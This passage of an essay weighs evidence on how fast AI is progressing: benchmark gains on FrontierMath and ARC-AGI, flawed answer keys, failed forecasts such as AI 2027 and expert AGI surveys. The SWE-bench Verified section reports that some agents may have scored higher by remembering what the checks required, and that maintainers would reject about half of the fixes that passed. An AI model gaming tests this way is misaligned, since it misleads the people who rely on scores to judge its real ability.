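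Scores on several difficult tests have since risen greatly. These include FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the two ARC-AGI tests, which contain unfamiliar puzzles that are much easier for people than for AI.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (2025) | 95% (2026) |
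| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

Brookings was partly right about the cause. The AI100 panel agrees that scaling up training is running into constraints, and progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. But Brookings underestimated how much progress the new approach would bring. Hacking and much of AI research have easily checked answers, and just over a year later METR attributed most of a speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI.

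Brookings also argued that exponential growth in a finite system can't go on for ever. That is true, but it would also be true if growth stopped only after another 10,000-fold increase in computing power, so it can't be used to predict when growth will end.

### What a beaten test proves

People who believe in a barrier to AI progress often point to a test that models fail, and say that the models lack some ability the test requires. When a model later passes, either it has acquired the ability or the test never required it. Either way, the earlier failure was poor evidence of a barrier. This has happened often. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that models now score near the maximum within months on tests meant to stay challenging for years, and that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam.

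Models' success on tests still doesn't prove that there is no barrier. Researchers prefer tests that they can score quickly and consistently, and developers work hardest on the abilities that well-known tests measure. If there is work that models can't learn to do, its quality is probably hard to score, and few benchmarks include such work.

Faulty tests make the record harder to interpret. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after finding errors that affected 42% of its problems. The later Tier 4 score in the table comes from the corrected version, which has 43 problems instead of 50. If a test's answer key is wrong, even a perfect model will lose marks, and scores may level off in a way that looks like a limit on AI.

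SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, has the opposite problem as well. Entrepreneur Middle East reports that AI agents now fix 96% of them. But OpenAI examined 138 of the problems in early 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of those (about 82) had faulty checks that reject some correct solutions. An agent could therefore fix every bug and still score as little as 84%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, so some agents may have scored higher by remembering what the checks required. METR asked maintainers of such software to review AI fixes that had passed the checks, and they would have rejected about half.

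### Predictions of rapid progress

People who expected very fast progress have also made mistakes. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI agents greatly help with AI research by the end of that year and outperform the best human programmers by March 2027. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the March 2027 milestone would arrive about a year late.

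Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. A rough test of this prediction is the "High" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, defined as an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. By OpenAI's assessment, no model it had released met that threshold until November 2026, so by this test Zuckerberg's prediction was about a year early.

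Naam found that OpenAI's systems fell behind the forecasts on real research tasks, which is better evidence against the fastest predictions. His finding covers only four months at one company, and METR's figures for Anthropic suggest rapid acceleration. But those figures come from benchmark scores, which can rise much faster than an agent's usefulness on messy projects.

Predictions that progress would stop have therefore done worse than predictions that it would be very fast. *AI 2027* and Zuckerberg were right about the direction but too early, mainly because they overestimated how soon AI would become useful in real work.

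### What experts expect

Brookings cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This is good evidence that many specialists doubt that scaling alone will be enough, but it doesn't show that they expect progress to stop. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect current approaches to produce a system that excels at hacking, or a new approach to produce general intelligence.

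Some of these sceptics have left the leading AI companies to develop other designs. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the field is returning to an "age of research", but with big computers. But the article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel of experts in April and May 2026. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required the AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

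The institute warns that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters in its 2022 tournament also underestimated progress. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who underestimates AI's progress in mathematics may still be right about when AGI will arrive, because AGI on this definition also requires skill at the kinds of work that benchmarks measure badly.

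In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues consider a wide range of outcomes plausible by 2030. Progress might slow or level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. A slowdown seems quite likely if spending can't keep growing fourfold a year. A halt by 2030 seems much less likely, because better methods would also have to stop compensating for shortages of money, text and chips.
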